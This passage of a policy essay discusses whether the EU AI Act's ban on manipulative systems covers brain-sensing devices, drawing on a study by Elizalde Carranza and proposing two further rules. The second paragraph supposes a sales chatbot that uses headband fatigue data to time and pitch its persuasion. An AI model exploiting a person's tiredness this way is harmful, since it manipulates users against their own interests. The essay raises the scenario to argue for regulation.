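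The case for precaution holds even if some of the four parts are still far off. People may start wearing brain sensors for games, sleep or safety at work long before anyone knows how to use them for persuasion. By then, companies could have large collections of brain data and businesses that depend on them, which would make new restrictions harder to introduce. Elizalde Carranza concludes that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) can apply to devices that alter behaviour by stimulating the brain, but not to those that only record its activity.

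That distinction may leave out the most practical danger. A headband that detects fatigue could pass this information to a sales chatbot, which would make its offer while the wearer is tired. Detecting fatigue is much easier than predicting a choice, and the chatbot would persuade the wearer in ordinary words over several minutes. The combined system might well fall under the ban if it caused significant harm, but an authority would first have to discover that the two products were exchanging data.

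UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), a summary of Elizalde Carranza's study, acknowledges that strict rules could push research out of Europe, and that neurotechnology may help people with paralysis or degenerative diseases. The Act exempts lawful medical treatment and research done before a product reaches the market. Two modest further rules would still let patients use implants to speak. One would forbid companies from using data about a person's brain activity or alertness to choose or time a sales pitch. The other would require a separate, deliberate confirmation before any device makes a purchase based on a brain signal.
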